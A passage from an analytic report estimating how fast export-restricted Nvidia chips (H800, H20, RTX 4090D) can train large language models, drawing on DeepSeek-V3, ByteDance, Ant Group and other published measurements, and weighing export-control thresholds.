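DeepSeek went further and trained V3 without tensor parallelism, a choice Zhao and colleagues attribute to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages on its 2,048 H800s and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers.

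Most of the remaining traffic is between experts and has to travel between servers over InfiniBand. DeepSeek had moved its bottleneck from a link that Nvidia had weakened to one that the export rules had not slowed. Each server has eight network cards, one per chip, and each card carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, in each direction. H100 clusters of the period used the same speed. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), on a large dense model that Nvidia trained on H100s, also lists eight 400-gigabit cards per server.

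**Limited routing** reduces the traffic on these cards. Each V3 layer has 256 routed experts, 32 on each of eight servers, and each token uses eight of them. Without a limit, those eight experts could be on eight different servers, and the sending chip would have to transmit eight copies. DeepSeek restricts each token to experts on at most four servers. The chip sends one copy to each of those servers, where the receiving chip forwards it over NVLink to the neighbours that hold the experts.

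This limit halves the worst-case number of copies. The average saving is smaller, roughly a quarter, because eight experts picked at random would occupy only about 5.3 servers.

With the same design, faster NVLink would have helped V3 very little. At the 160 GB/s that DeepSeek gets in practice, NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as a network card, so it can forward each arriving token to an average of 3.2 experts before it becomes the bottleneck. A token with eight experts on four servers averages only two per server, so even the H800's reduced NVLink has spare capacity when the network cards are full.

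**Overlapping** communication with computation hides the remaining traffic. DeepSeek's report puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so without overlap a step would take nearly twice as long. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that pairs two pieces of the batch, one moving forward through the network and one moving back. It interleaves their steps so that the chip computes for one piece while the other piece's data is in transit. DeepSeek says this hides both the expert traffic and the pipeline traffic completely.

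DualPipe feeds the pipeline from both ends, so it needs two copies of the parameters in memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that feeding from both ends turned out to be unnecessary, which means a later team can skip the second copy.

**A multi-plane network** connects the servers. The first chip and network card in every server belong to one network, the second to another, and so on, making eight networks or "planes". Zhao and colleagues compared this design with a conventional single network on all 2,048 chips and found almost no difference in speed. The multi-plane network processed 272.8 billion tokens a day and the single network 272.5 billion.

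A multi-plane network costs less at larger sizes. With the switches DeepSeek used, two layers can connect 16,384 chips in a multi-plane network but only 2,048 in an ordinary one. A larger ordinary network needs a third layer, which raises the cost per connection from about $4,400 to $7,500. DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000 chips, for what the paper calls policy and regulatory reasons. At that size it gained almost nothing from the design, so the network doesn't help explain V3's training speed.

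### What the workaround cost

Moving data takes up part of the processor. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of cores that do its arithmetic, and the technical report confirms that DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15%, for communication. (Zhao and colleagues write "up to 20".) The matrix units in those blocks sit almost idle.

The loss of speed is probably a little smaller. Fei and colleagues found that when communication occupied about 10% of an H800's multiprocessors, the arithmetic in each layer slowed by about 8%. If the slowdown is proportional, occupying 15% would slow the arithmetic by around 12%. Overlapping communication and arithmetic can also slow both because they compete for memory and cache. *Hiding Communication Cost in Distributed LLM Training via Micro-batch Co-execution* reports a slowdown of 20 to 30% when ordinary software runs them side by side.

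Most of this would also have applied to an H100, because its multiprocessors have to feed the same network cards. Conventional software can use even more multiprocessors, with expert traffic occupying up to 32 in the HOCCL measurements. Fei and colleagues also recovered some of the capacity by moving the copying for pipeline and data-parallel traffic to the chip's DMA engines, which are separate units for transferring memory. This raised training throughput by up to 5%.

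DeepSeek's pipeline also leaves chips idle. Zhao and colleagues time a training step at 19.9 seconds, of which chips spend 2.1 seconds, or 10%, waiting for work. If faster NVLink had removed both this waiting and the need for the 20 multiprocessors, throughput would have risen by about 31%. That is an upper limit on what faster links could have added through these two routes. A real H100 cluster would fall well short of it, since H100 clusters also run pipelines and send traffic between servers.

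The cost of the engineering effort is harder to estimate. DeepSeek built its own training framework, HAI-LLM, from scratch. Its engineers wrote communication routines to fit the cluster's layout and the model's routing, tuned by hand how many multiprocessors to assign to each job, and used custom instructions in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. They also had to choose the model's architecture and its routing limit with the hardware in mind.

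Much of this work only has to be done once. DeepSeek has released its expert-communication library, DeepEP, so a team starting now doesn't have to repeat all of the work. It still needs people who can adapt such code to a different model and cluster. For a programme without them, ordinary tensor-parallel performance is a better basis for estimates than V3's performance.

### The speed DeepSeek achieved

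DeepSeek published enough numbers to calculate how fast its H800s ran. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours and covered 14.8 trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues estimate that each token required about 250 billion operations.

> Total arithmetic: 250 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations
>
> Total chip time: 2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds
>
> Speed per chip: 3.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ = 386 TFLOPS

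That is 39% of the H800's BF16 peak. It agrees with the paper's own measurement of 385 TFLOPS and 38.9%.

The two figures are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The report gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours. The measured 272.8 billion tokens a day also works out to 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion. DeepSeek seems to have multiplied its normal GPU-hours per trillion tokens by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours its cluster was in use.

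If so, the total leaves out stoppages. On 2,048 chips, 2.664 million GPU-hours takes 54 days. DeepSeek says that pre-training took less than two months, which allows about a week of downtime at most. Pre-training may therefore have occupied the cluster for up to 3 million GPU-hours. In the formula for usable compute, 39% belongs in the utilisation term, and downtime needs a separate deduction.

The result also depends on how operations are counted. The rule of six operations per active parameter gives 222 billion per token instead of 250 billion, which would lower the result to 343 TFLOPS, or 35% of peak. The missing 28 billion are mostly attention. A second measurement in the paper supports this, giving 432 TFLOPS, or 43.7% of peak, for the same run by counting the whole attention matrix, including the half that a model predicting the next token never needs. Counting that half adds 47 TFLOPS,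 which at 1,542 tokens per second per chip is 30 billion operations per token, close to the missing 28 billion. The same run can therefore be correctly reported as 35%, 39% or 44% of peak, with the 39% figure counting the arithmetic the model requires.

All three percentages are measured against the BF16 peak, although DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in FP8, which has a peak twice as high. Against the FP8 peak, 39% becomes about 19%. V3's utilisation therefore can't be compared directly with that of a model trained in BF16, and it doesn't prove that an H800 matches an H100. The evidence that the slower links slowed training only slightly is DeepSeek's design, in which expert traffic reaches the network cards' bandwidth limit before NVLink's and is sent while the GPUs compute.

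The full training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, including 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for post-training. This total excludes earlier research and test runs, so it measures the compute used to train the final model and is a poor guide to how many chips DeepSeek needed to develop it.

### How far this carries over to dense models

A dense model has no experts, so there is no expert traffic to limit. Its team can still copy the other half of DeepSeek's approach and replace tensor parallelism with pipeline and data parallelism, although a lack of memory often prevents this.

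Engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou ran into the problem on H800s. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Training of Large Language Models using Efficient Activation Rematerialization*, estimated step times for a dense model with 175 billion parameters on 256 chips. With four-way tensor parallelism, a step would take 8.9 seconds, but each chip would need about 89 GB of memory and an H800 has 80 GB. Eight-way tensor parallelism fits in memory but uses the slow links more heavily, so a step would take 10.2 seconds, 14% longer.

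They then reduced the GPU memory needed by moving some activations to the server's main memory until the backward pass and recomputing others that take little arithmetic to restore. Together with a better search for ways to split the model, this raised utilisation from 32.3% to 42.7% for training on texts of 32,768 tokens.

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, also a dense model with eight-way tensor parallelism, reached 42.4% utilisation on 1,536 H100s. The H800 result is similar, but the comparison favours the H800 because its run used long texts, for which attention adds a lot of arithmetic and no tensor-parallel traffic. The results still show that a dense model can reach ordinary H100 utilisation on H800s when a capable team tunes the software for it.

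Splitting a small model across too many chips lowers utilisation. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) reports tests of a 12-billion-parameter model on 16 chips, apparently A800s. Widening tensor parallelism from four chips to eight reduced utilisation from about 46% to 32%. The links can't explain the whole drop, because chips also process smaller slices of a matrix less efficiently. An H100 would lose efficiency in the same way, so at most part of the drop should count towards the H800's link penalty.

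Very large dense models have an advantage here because their layers are wide. They also do far more arithmetic per token, so there is more computation to overlap with communication. Llama 3.1 405B does about 2,450 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as V3.

For a dense model trained on H800s, a deduction of about 10% from H100 throughput is reasonable if nothing else is known about the software. The whole-run inference from Flux gives about 7%, and the layer calculation gives 19% with no overlap. A deduction of about 20% is more suitable for a team that uses eight-way tensor parallelism with standard software and narrow layers. For an MoE model designed around the chip, as V3 was, the deduction for slow links should be close to zero.

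### Borrowing bandwidth from idle links

Software can also add bandwidth by using other connections. An H800's PCIe connection, rated at 128 GB/s in both directions together, is mostly idle while NVLink is busy. Its bandwidth equals 32% of the H800's NVLink bandwidth, compared with 14% of the H100's. FlexLink, developed at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, sends part of each exchange over PCIe, through the server's main memory and the network cards. It adjusts how much data each path carries while running, so that the slower paths don't delay NVLink transfers.

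The headline improvement of up to 27% applies to small groups of chips. Shen and colleagues measured a 26% gain for all-reduce between two H800s and a 27% gain for all-gather among four. In an all-gather, every chip collects the others' data without adding it up. With all eight chips, all-gather still gained 19 to 24%, but all-reduce gained only 2%. A ring of eight needs 14 consecutive steps for an all-reduce, twice as many as for an all-gather, and the slow paths add a delay to each step.

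The example layer uses all-reduces among eight chips, so FlexLink would shorten it by less than 1%. Many teams split each all-reduce into two halves, the second of which is an all-gather. If the all-gather became 20 to 24% faster, the layer would take about 0.2 ms (3%) less. The FlexLink paper has no end-to-end training test to confirm this.

FlexLink would also compete with DeepSeek's method for bandwidth. It relies on idle PCIe connections and network cards, but V3's design keeps the network cards busy with expert traffic. A programme can't use the same bandwidth for both, so FlexLink is most useful to teams that train dense models and leave those links idle for much of each step.

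## Estimating the cost of less arithmetic: the H20

Nvidia weakened the H20 in the opposite way to the H800. It kept the H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, fitted more and faster memory, and cut BF16 throughput from 989 to 148 TFLOPS, 15% of the H100's. In most training runs, an H20 should still reach more than 15% of an H100's training speed, because the H100 spends only part of its time on arithmetic and the H20 is at least as fast at nearly everything else.

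### Why the H20 wastes less of its peak

The H100's balance point is about 295 operations per byte of memory traffic. The H20's is 37 (148 TFLOPS divided by 4.0 TB/s), so a batch of 37 tokens is enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 295 tokens on an H100.

Dense pre-training uses batches far above either number, but MoE models divide each batch among many experts. If the router spreads 8,192 tokens evenly over 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, every expert receives 256 tokens. Memory bandwidth would then limit an H100 to at most 87% of its peak. An H20 would have seven times as many tokens per expert as it needs to avoid that limit.

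The H20's links have even more spare capacity. At peak BF16 speed, an H20 does about 330 operations in the time it takes to send one byte over NVLink, compared with 2,200 for an H100 and 4,900 for an H800.

Steps such as rescaling activations, choosing experts and copying tokens into the right order involve hardly any arithmetic. Their speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so an H20 can finish them in about 16% less time than an H100.

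The effect on a whole training step depends on how much of it is matrix multiplication. Suppose multiplication takes 70 of every 100 seconds on an H100, which is the share Nvidia measured for Llama 3 405B, and the other 30 seconds of work take just as long on an H20. The multiplication would then take 468 seconds on the H20, for a total of 498, so the H20 would run at 20% of the H100's speed. If multiplication takes 50 of the 100 seconds, which is closer to DeepSeek-V3, the total would be 384 seconds and the H20 would run at 26% of the H100's speed. The H20's utilisation would be 1.3 times the H100's in the first case and 1.7 times in the second.

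In the example layer used for the H800, an H20 running at 60% of its peak would take 29.6 ms for arithmetic and 1.04 ms for communication. With no overlap between the two, the total would be 30.6 ms, making the H20 22% as fast as an H800 and 18% as fast as an H100.

### A kernel test

Well-written software can remove most of the H20's advantage in matrix multiplication itself. *Static Batching of Irregular Workloads on GPUs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel (a program that runs one operation on the GPU) that Alibaba engineers wrote for MoE models. Experts receive different numbers of tokens, so their multiplications differ in size. The kernel launches all the multiplications together, splits each into suitably sized tiles, and skips experts with no tokens.

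The kernel reached up to 95% of peak on the H20, or about 141 TFLOPS, and up to 91% on the H800, or about 900 TFLOPS. The H20 therefore ran at about 16% of the H800's speed, slightly more than the ratio of their peaks. Both figures are best cases, and the kernel is for inference (running finished models), so the test is weak evidence about a whole training run. It does give a useful lower bound on the H20's relative speed, which would be about 16% if engineers could hide every delay on the H800 other than arithmetic.

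### Training tests against the A800

*Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* reports the best-controlled training comparison, which uses the same 12.1-billion-parameter dense model on 16 H20s and on 16 A800s. The table gives samples per second for 6,144-token texts with the paper's proposed schedule.

| How the model was split | H20 | A800 | H20 as share of A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-way tensor, 4 pipeline stages | 3.44 | 4.83 | 71% |
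| 8-way tensor, 2 pipeline stages | 2.89 | 3.49 | 83% |

The H20 has 47% of the A800's peak throughput, so its utilisation was 1.5 times the A800's with the four-way split and 1.75 times with the eight-way split. With a standard schedule, which hides less of the communication, the H20 reached 90% of the A800's speed with the eight-way split.

An H800 has the same NVLink speed as an A800 but about three times the arithmetic throughput, so with the same software its utilisation should be no higher than the A800's. Multiplying the 15% peak ratio by 1.5 and 1.75 suggests that an H20 is worth at least 22% of an H800 with the four-way split and 26% with the eight-way split. The standard schedule gives 28% for the eight-way split. This inference is weakened by the H20 being a newer generation of chip than the A800, which may explain some of its higher utilisation, because an H800 would share that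 benefit.

The same data help show how much of the slowdown from eight-way tensor parallelism comes from slow links, a question the H800 estimate left open. Going from a four-way to an eight-way split lowered throughput by 28% on the A800s and by 16% on the H20s. Communication takes up little of an H20's time, so most of its 16% loss probably comes from cutting the matrices into smaller pieces. Faster links would therefore have recovered less than half of the A800s' loss.

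#### The 93% figure

The paper's utilisation figures for the H20 range from 59% to 93%, and an analyst should not copy them into an estimate. The highest comes from a run that processed 2.74 samples per second, each 8,192 tokens long, or about 22,400 tokens per second on 16 chips. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 102 TFLOPS per chip, or 69% of peak. Adding the attention arithmetic for a model of this shape raises utilisation to about 76%. The published 93% seems to include a higher count of attention operations. The paper uses the same counting method for both chips, so the comparison with the A800 still holds.

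Even 76% is far above the 35 to 45% typical of large runs on H100s and H800s. Part of the gap comes from the small size of the test, since 16 chips spend less time waiting for each other than the chips in a large run do.

#### Extra memory brought little

The H20 has 96 GB of memory, 16 GB more than an H800. The researchers tried to use the extra memory by giving each chip more text at a time, which makes the multiplications larger. With an eight-way split, going from one sample to two raised the standard schedule's throughput by 4%. With three samples, the standard schedule ran out of memory. A schedule that needs less memory completed the run in 90 GB, but its throughput was 20% lower than with two samples. This was the only completed run that needed more than 80 GB, and it had the lowest throughput of the set.

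Extra memory may help a larger model more, because a team can split the model across fewer chips. On the H20s, reducing tensor parallelism from eight-way to two-way raised throughput by 31% at the 6,144-token length, a useful gain but small compared with a nearly sevenfold cut in arithmetic.

### MoE models

ByteDance's *MegaScale-MoE* paper (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares 32 H800s, 32 A100s and 32 H20s, each set separately training Mixtral-8x7B, an MoE model with eight experts per layer. The training runs used either Nvidia's Megatron-LM with eight-way tensor parallelism or ByteDance's own MegaScale-MoE system, which spreads the experts over a server's eight chips and divides the text among those chips for attention.

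Utilisation fell as the chips' arithmetic speed rose, so it was highest on the H20 and lowest on the H800. The paper shows the results in a bar chart without printing the values, so they support the ranking but not an exact ratio. Jin and colleagues attribute the decline to memory bandwidth, which has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Routing tokens and rearranging them for the experts both depend on bandwidth, and matrix multiplication becomes less efficient when memory can't supply data fast enough.

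Their paper also has a formula for whether the chips can hide expert traffic behind the experts' own arithmetic:

> computing time ÷ communication time ≈ 1.5 × inner width of an expert × link bandwidth ÷ peak throughput

If the result is above 1, computing takes longer than communication, so the communication can stay hidden. The number of experts and the batch size cancel out. For Mixtral, whose experts have an inner width of 14,336, the formula gives about 4 for an H800 and 65 for an H20 at rated one-way NVLink speed, so both chips can hide the communication.

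Many newer models use far narrower experts. For DeepSeekMoE, whose experts have an inner width of 1,408, the result is 0.4 on an H800, just under 1 on an H100 and 6.4 on an H20. An H800 server would spend more than twice as long moving tokens between these experts as computing with them, unless the software scheduled other work during the transfers. The H20 gains most from this kind of model. It also gains when traffic leaves the server, because a network card of a given speed has to keep up with only a seventh as much arithmetic.

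ByteDance's software raised utilisation by up to 1.58 times over Megatron-LM in the three-chip comparison, mainly by reducing communication and overlapping the rest with computation. Such improvements help an H800 more than an H20, which has little communication time to save. A skilled team therefore narrows the H20's lead in utilisation, which makes each H20 worth a smaller fraction of an H800.

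Jin and colleagues report that their 352-billion-parameter MoE model reached 32.5% utilisation on 240 H800s and 27.9% on 1,440, with the same total batch size. The closest equivalent for the H20 comes from serving a finished model. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), a guide to running DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, reports that each server processes 16,500 prompt tokens per second. R1 has the same 37 billion active parameters as V3, so with eight chips per server this is about 153 TFLOPS per chip, or 52% of the H20's FP8 peak. Processing a prompt resembles the forward pass of a training step. A training run would probably fall below 52%, because it also has to run the backward pass, exchange gradients and wait for the pipeline.

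### How many H20s replace one H800

These estimates use different methods, and most of them fall between a fifth and just over a quarter.

| Basis of the estimate | One H20 as share of one H800 |
|---|---|
| Peak throughput only | 15% |
| Best results of Alibaba's kernel | 16% |
| Example layer, no overlap | 22% |
| A800 comparison, 4-way tensor parallelism | at least 22% |
| A800 comparison, 8-way tensor parallelism | at least 26% |
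| The same with a standard schedule | at least 28% |

For BF16 pre-training, a reasonable estimate is that an H20 runs at 20 to 25% of an H800's speed, so a programme needs four or five H20s to match one H800. An estimate near 16% is better for a team like DeepSeek's, which can hide nearly all communication on its H800s, while 28% is plausible for a team that runs eight-way tensor parallelism with ordinary software.

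"At least" in the table depends on an H800 doing no better than an A800 with the same software. The A800 tests also used only 16 chips. Replacing 2,000 H800s would take 8,000 to 10,000 H20s, and the larger cluster would lose more time to waiting and failures. These two errors work in opposite directions, which is one reason not to raise the range to match the highest rows.

In the formula for usable compute, an analyst can keep the H20's own peak and raise its utilisation instead. The range corresponds to 53 to 67% utilisation on H20s for a dense model that would reach 40% on H800s, and 40 to 50% for an MoE model that would reach 30%. Using the H800's utilisation for both chips would understate the H20s' usable compute by 25 to 40%.

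Replacing one H800 with four or five H20s could more than double the electricity needed for the same training, because the H20s have a combined power limit of 1,600 to 2,000 W, compared with 700 W for the H800.

The range does not apply to generating text, where memory bandwidth matters more and the H20 can perform nearly as well as an H100 or even better.

### Was Hunyuan-Large trained on H20s?

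In November 2024 the Chinese internet company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, an MoE model with 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that Tencent trained it on H20s, and that this shows export controls based on hardware thresholds are futile.

Their main evidence is the README file that Tencent published with the code. They report that it explicitly names the H20 as the training chip. They also examined the training script and ruled out other hardware step by step:

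- The script uses NCCL, a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips.
- It uses BF16, which Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation.
- It lets chips in different servers exchange data directly over InfiniBand, a feature Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips.

This leaves the A100, the H100 and their variants. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code can't narrow the list further, so the case for the H20 depends on the README.

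The README doesn't establish which chips were used for pre-training, because its mention of the H20 may refer only to fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model with a small amount of extra data. Tencent's *Hunyuan Large* model card, which describes the model's design and benchmark results, doesn't list the training hardware.

The script is consistent with this possibility. It splits the parameters, gradients and optimizer data across all the chips and can move some of them to the servers' main memory, which suits users adapting a very large model on a few servers. A company pre-training the same model on thousands of chips would more likely also use pipeline and expert parallelism.

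Tencent could still have used H20s, which would have been adequate for the job. At six operations per active parameter per token, Hunyuan-Large needs about 3.1 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens. If each H20 delivers 60 to 75 TFLOPS on such a model, in line with the working range, 10,000 of them would process a trillion tokens in five or six days. Tencent may therefore have trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, but this is too uncertain for the model to be used to calibrate their speed.

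#### The three-quarters claim

*Whack-a-Chip* also states that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. For training, this overstates the H20's performance by a factor of three or more. The paper's source is an article on the hardware news site Wccftech, whose headline gives the H20 "28% Lower Performance" than the H100 without specifying a number format or a task.

The three-quarters figure can't be right for any well-run training job. An H20 peaks at 148 TFLOPS in BF16. Even running at that peak, it would reach three-quarters of an H100's output only if the H100 delivered no more than 197 TFLOPS, or 20% of its own peak. If the H20 ran at a more realistic 50 to 70% of peak, the H100 would have to be running at 10 to 14%.

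An analyst who counted each H20 as three-quarters of an H100 would estimate that 10,000 H20s have the training compute of 7,500 H100s. The working range puts the equivalent at 2,000 to 2,500 H800s, or slightly fewer H100s.

#### Are thresholds futile?

Gupta and colleagues' broader argument doesn't depend on that number. They contend that better software lets companies train leading models on chips the rules allow, and that if Washington lowers the threshold, Nvidia will design another chip just below it and Chinese companies will adapt again. They recommend that the government instead identify harmful uses of AI, build benchmarks for them, and test what models trained on limited hardware can do.

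The software techniques in the paper (MoE designs, shorter number formats and ways of dividing a model across chips) also work on an H100. A technique that doubles the output of both chips leaves the H20 just as far behind in relative terms, and better overlap of communication with computation helps the H100 more. The H20's larger memory is an advantage, and the paper suggests that memory can matter more than fast cores. In the 12-billion-parameter tests, however, the extra memory made almost no difference.

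The argument is stronger about what the 2023 rule didn't restrict. The rule limits how much arithmetic each chip can do, but not how many chips a company can buy, and the H20's fast memory and links let large clusters work efficiently. A company with enough money, electricity and supply can make up for the weaker chip by buying four or five times as many.

Whether the threshold failed therefore depends on its purpose. It could not stop a large company from training one model the size of Hunyuan-Large, but it cut each chip's training compute by at least three-quarters, which matters to a developer that wants to train many such models or much larger ones.

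### Ling-Plus and the price of cheaper chips

Ant Group provides better evidence of training on weaker hardware, although it doesn't name its chips. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) describes Ling-Plus, an MoE model with 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. Ant Group pre-trained it on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of hardware, partly because its best chips were in demand for serving users at busy times.

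The report lists each device's peak throughput, memory and estimated hourly cost in Chinese yuan (RMB). It puts the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million RMB on device D and about 5.08 million on a "lower-specification hardware system", a saving of 20%. The last column below is calculated from these costs, using the rule of six operations per active parameter. For every device except D, the calculation is based on the assumption that the cheaper system consisted of that device alone.

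| Device | Peak TFLOPS | Memory | RMB per hour | Matching Nvidia chip | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7.00 | none | 18% |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.50 | none | 35% |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10.00 | A100 or A800 | 30% |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.50 | H100 or H800 | 21% |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 | H20 | 36% |

Device E matches the H20 in throughput, memory and support for FP8. If the cheaper system consisted of H20s, each delivered about 53 TFLOPS, compared with 208 for device D. An H20 would then have done 26% of a flagship's work, close to the top of the working range.

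The report doesn't say that it was, and the device can't be identified from the cost figures because all the implied utilisations in the table are plausible. The table lists the devices in descending order of availability, with E last, so Ant may have relied more on the others for Ling-Plus. By September 2025 Ant's position had changed. LMSYS describes H20s as widely available and says Ant operates very large clusters of them.

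#### Why the saving looks large

The H20 (device E) cost 38% more per TFLOPS of peak throughput than device D. It could save money only by using a much larger share of its peak than device D did, and a 20% saving would require 1.7 times device D's utilisation.

Device D performed poorly, which makes it easier to beat in this comparison. Its 21% utilisation can be checked from its cost. Dividing 6.35 million RMB by 27.5 RMB per chip-hour gives about 231,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Performing the required 1.73 × 10²³ operations in that time works out to 208 TFLOPS per chip. The rule of six leaves out attention, so the true utilisation was a little higher.

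At 26% utilisation, device D would have cost the same as the cheaper system. ByteDance reached 28 to 32% on H800s. Excluding the attention arithmetic would lower that by only about one percentage point, leaving it slightly above 26%. At ByteDance's efficiency, device D would have cost roughly 4.1 to 4.9 million RMB per trillion tokens, and the cheaper system would have saved nothing. The two companies trained different models, so this doesn't prove that Ant could have matched ByteDance. Ant's engineers might also have found ways to speed up the cheaper system.

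The result also depends on hourly prices. By Ant's estimates, an H20 cost 20.5% as much per hour as a flagship, so it saves money if it does more than 20.5% as much work per hour. This threshold is near the bottom of the 20 to 25% range, so at these prices the choice between the two chips made little difference to the cost of training. Ant's 20% saving does not show that weaker chips train models more efficiently.

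Moving a run between kinds of hardware has costs that the hourly prices may not include. *Every FLOP Counts* describes operations that were missing or behaved differently on some devices, and small rounding differences that built up over a long run until the results diverged. Ant had to build tools to find such faults and keep data synchronised between clusters. A programme that uses only H20s avoids most of these problems because H20s run the same Nvidia software as the H100.

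## Estimating what gaming cards can do: the RTX 4090D and memory-upgraded cards

The RTX 4090D has twice the H20's score under the export rules and about the same BF16 peak, 147 TFLOPS, but it is usually worse for training a large model. It has a quarter of the H20's memory (24 GB versus 96 GB), a quarter of its memory bandwidth (1.0 TB/s versus 4.0 TB/s) and no NVLink. Cards in the same server communicate over PCIe, which carries 32 GB/s in each direction, compared with 450 GB/s over the H20's NVLink.

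The lower memory bandwidth does the least harm. The 4090D's balance point is about 147 operations per byte, which dense pre-training easily exceeds, so the low bandwidth mostly slows the parts of training that involve little arithmetic. In the earlier example, a step takes 100 seconds on an H100, including 70 seconds of matrix multiplication. On a 4090D, the multiplication would take 471 seconds and the rest would take 100 if memory bandwidth limits everything else. The total would be 571 seconds, compared with 498 on an H20. If the H100's time were split evenly between multiplication and other work, the step would take 504 seconds on the 4090D and 384 on the H20. Excluding communication, the 4090D therefore runs at 76 to 87% of the H20's speed.

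### The example layer over PCIe

On paper, the 4090D has about as much link bandwidth relative to its computing speed as the H800. Dividing 147 TFLOPS by 32 GB/s gives 4,600 operations per byte sent, compared with 4,900 for the H800. In practice the 4090D does worse, because Nvidia's drivers block direct transfers between gaming cards. Data has to go through the server's main memory instead, which roughly halves the transfer speed.

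With eight-way tensor parallelism, the example layer used for the H800 and H20 requires each card to do 2.6 trillion operations and send 470 MB. The table assumes that arithmetic runs at 60% of peak and does not overlap with communication.

| Chip and link | Arithmetic | Communication | Total | Speed relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, NVLink | 29.6 ms | 1.0 ms | 30.6 ms | 100% |
| 4090D, full PCIe speed (32 GB/s) | 29.8 ms | 14.7 ms | 44.5 ms | 69% |
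| 4090D, through main memory (16 GB/s) | 29.8 ms | 29.4 ms | 59.2 ms | 52% |

With standard drivers, a 4090D therefore spends as long communicating as computing, and it processes the layer at 11% of an H800's speed.

Even 16 GB/s is optimistic when eight cards communicate at once. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured transfers between eight RTX 5090s, whose PCIe 5.0 connections are twice as fast as the 4090D's. With the restriction in place, a single transfer reached 31.5 GB/s, but an all-reduce among all eight cards reached only 14.75 GB/s. If 4090Ds on PCIe 4.0 achieved half that all-reduce speed, communication for the example layer would take 64 ms, twice as long as the arithmetic.

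The restriction is in Nvidia's software, and the Puro-2B team removed it by modifying the driver, a change Nvidia does not support. The eight-card all-reduce then ran at 27.3 GB/s, nearly twice as fast as before but still far below NVLink speeds. An inventory of cards won't show which drivers a cluster runs, so an analyst should allow for both standard and modified drivers.

Tests on data-centre cards support the layer calculation. Chang and colleagues found that hiding tensor-parallel communication sped up training by at most 5% on A100s with NVLink, but by up to 24% on A100s with only PCIe. A 24% speedup means communication had taken at least 19% of the running time. The A100 comes with direct transfers enabled, so gaming cards would probably lose more time to communication.

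Engineers who train on gaming cards therefore avoid tensor parallelism, so the 52% in the table is a poor estimate of what a competent team would achieve. Results from teams that split the model in other ways give a better estimate.

### Training in a single server

*LLMQ*, whose matrix-multiplication test appeared earlier, gives the most detailed measurements for a single machine. Its software trains models on up to four RTX 4090s in a workstation. In tests, it trained a 32-billion-parameter model at 3,400 tokens per second and 51% utilisation, using FP8 for most of the multiplication. Four L40S data-centre cards reached 29% utilisation.

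A 32-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on four such cards. LLMQ uses shorter number formats than the 16-byte rule assumes, but the parameters and Adam's two running averages still take 6 bytes per parameter, or 192 GB, and the cards hold 96 GB in total. The software gets around this in several ways:

- It divides the optimizer's data among the cards and can also divide the parameters and gradients.
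- It moves whatever doesn't fit to the server's main memory and fetches it back one layer at a time, while the card is still working on the previous layer.
- It recomputes activations instead of storing them.
- It transfers data with the cards' copy (DMA) engines instead of their multiprocessors.

The software stores the parameters in main memory, and each card reads them when needed. This adds relatively little overhead because data travelling between the cards has to pass through main memory anyway.

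Using the copy engines makes the biggest measured difference. For a 14-billion-parameter model, switching to them from Nvidia's standard communication library raised throughput from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. On the L40S cards, which can exchange data directly, the same switch raised throughput by only 4%. A team running standard software on gaming cards might therefore get little more than half of LLMQ's speed.

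#### Reading the 51% and 29%

The L40S cards processed 4,200 tokens per second, 24% more than the 4090s, despite their lower utilisation. Their utilisation was lower because their advertised peak is more than twice as high. In the BF16 multiplication test mentioned earlier, they reached only three quarters of their peak, apparently because of heat or power limits. If they fall equally short in FP8, the 4090s ran at about 50% of the speed they can actually achieve, and the L40S cards at about 39%.

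BF16 results are easier to compare with the estimates for other chips. In BF16 the 4090s processed 2,200 tokens per second at 65% utilisation, or about 106 TFLOPS per card by the rule of six operations per parameter. These tests used the ordinary RTX 4090, which has 16,384 shader units (basic arithmetic cores), compared with 14,592 in the 4090D, according to Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super*. Scaling by the number of cores gives about 94 TFLOPS for a 4090D, which is 64% of its peak and within the 53 to 67% estimated for H20s on dense models.

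The 32-billion-parameter result is only a speed test. The LLMQ project trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 or 30 billion tokens, and fine-tuned existing models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. At 3,400 tokens per second, four cards would need six years to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 640 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The paper predicts that people will use the software where compute is scarce, and estimates that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens would take five weeks.

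#### Eight cards instead of four

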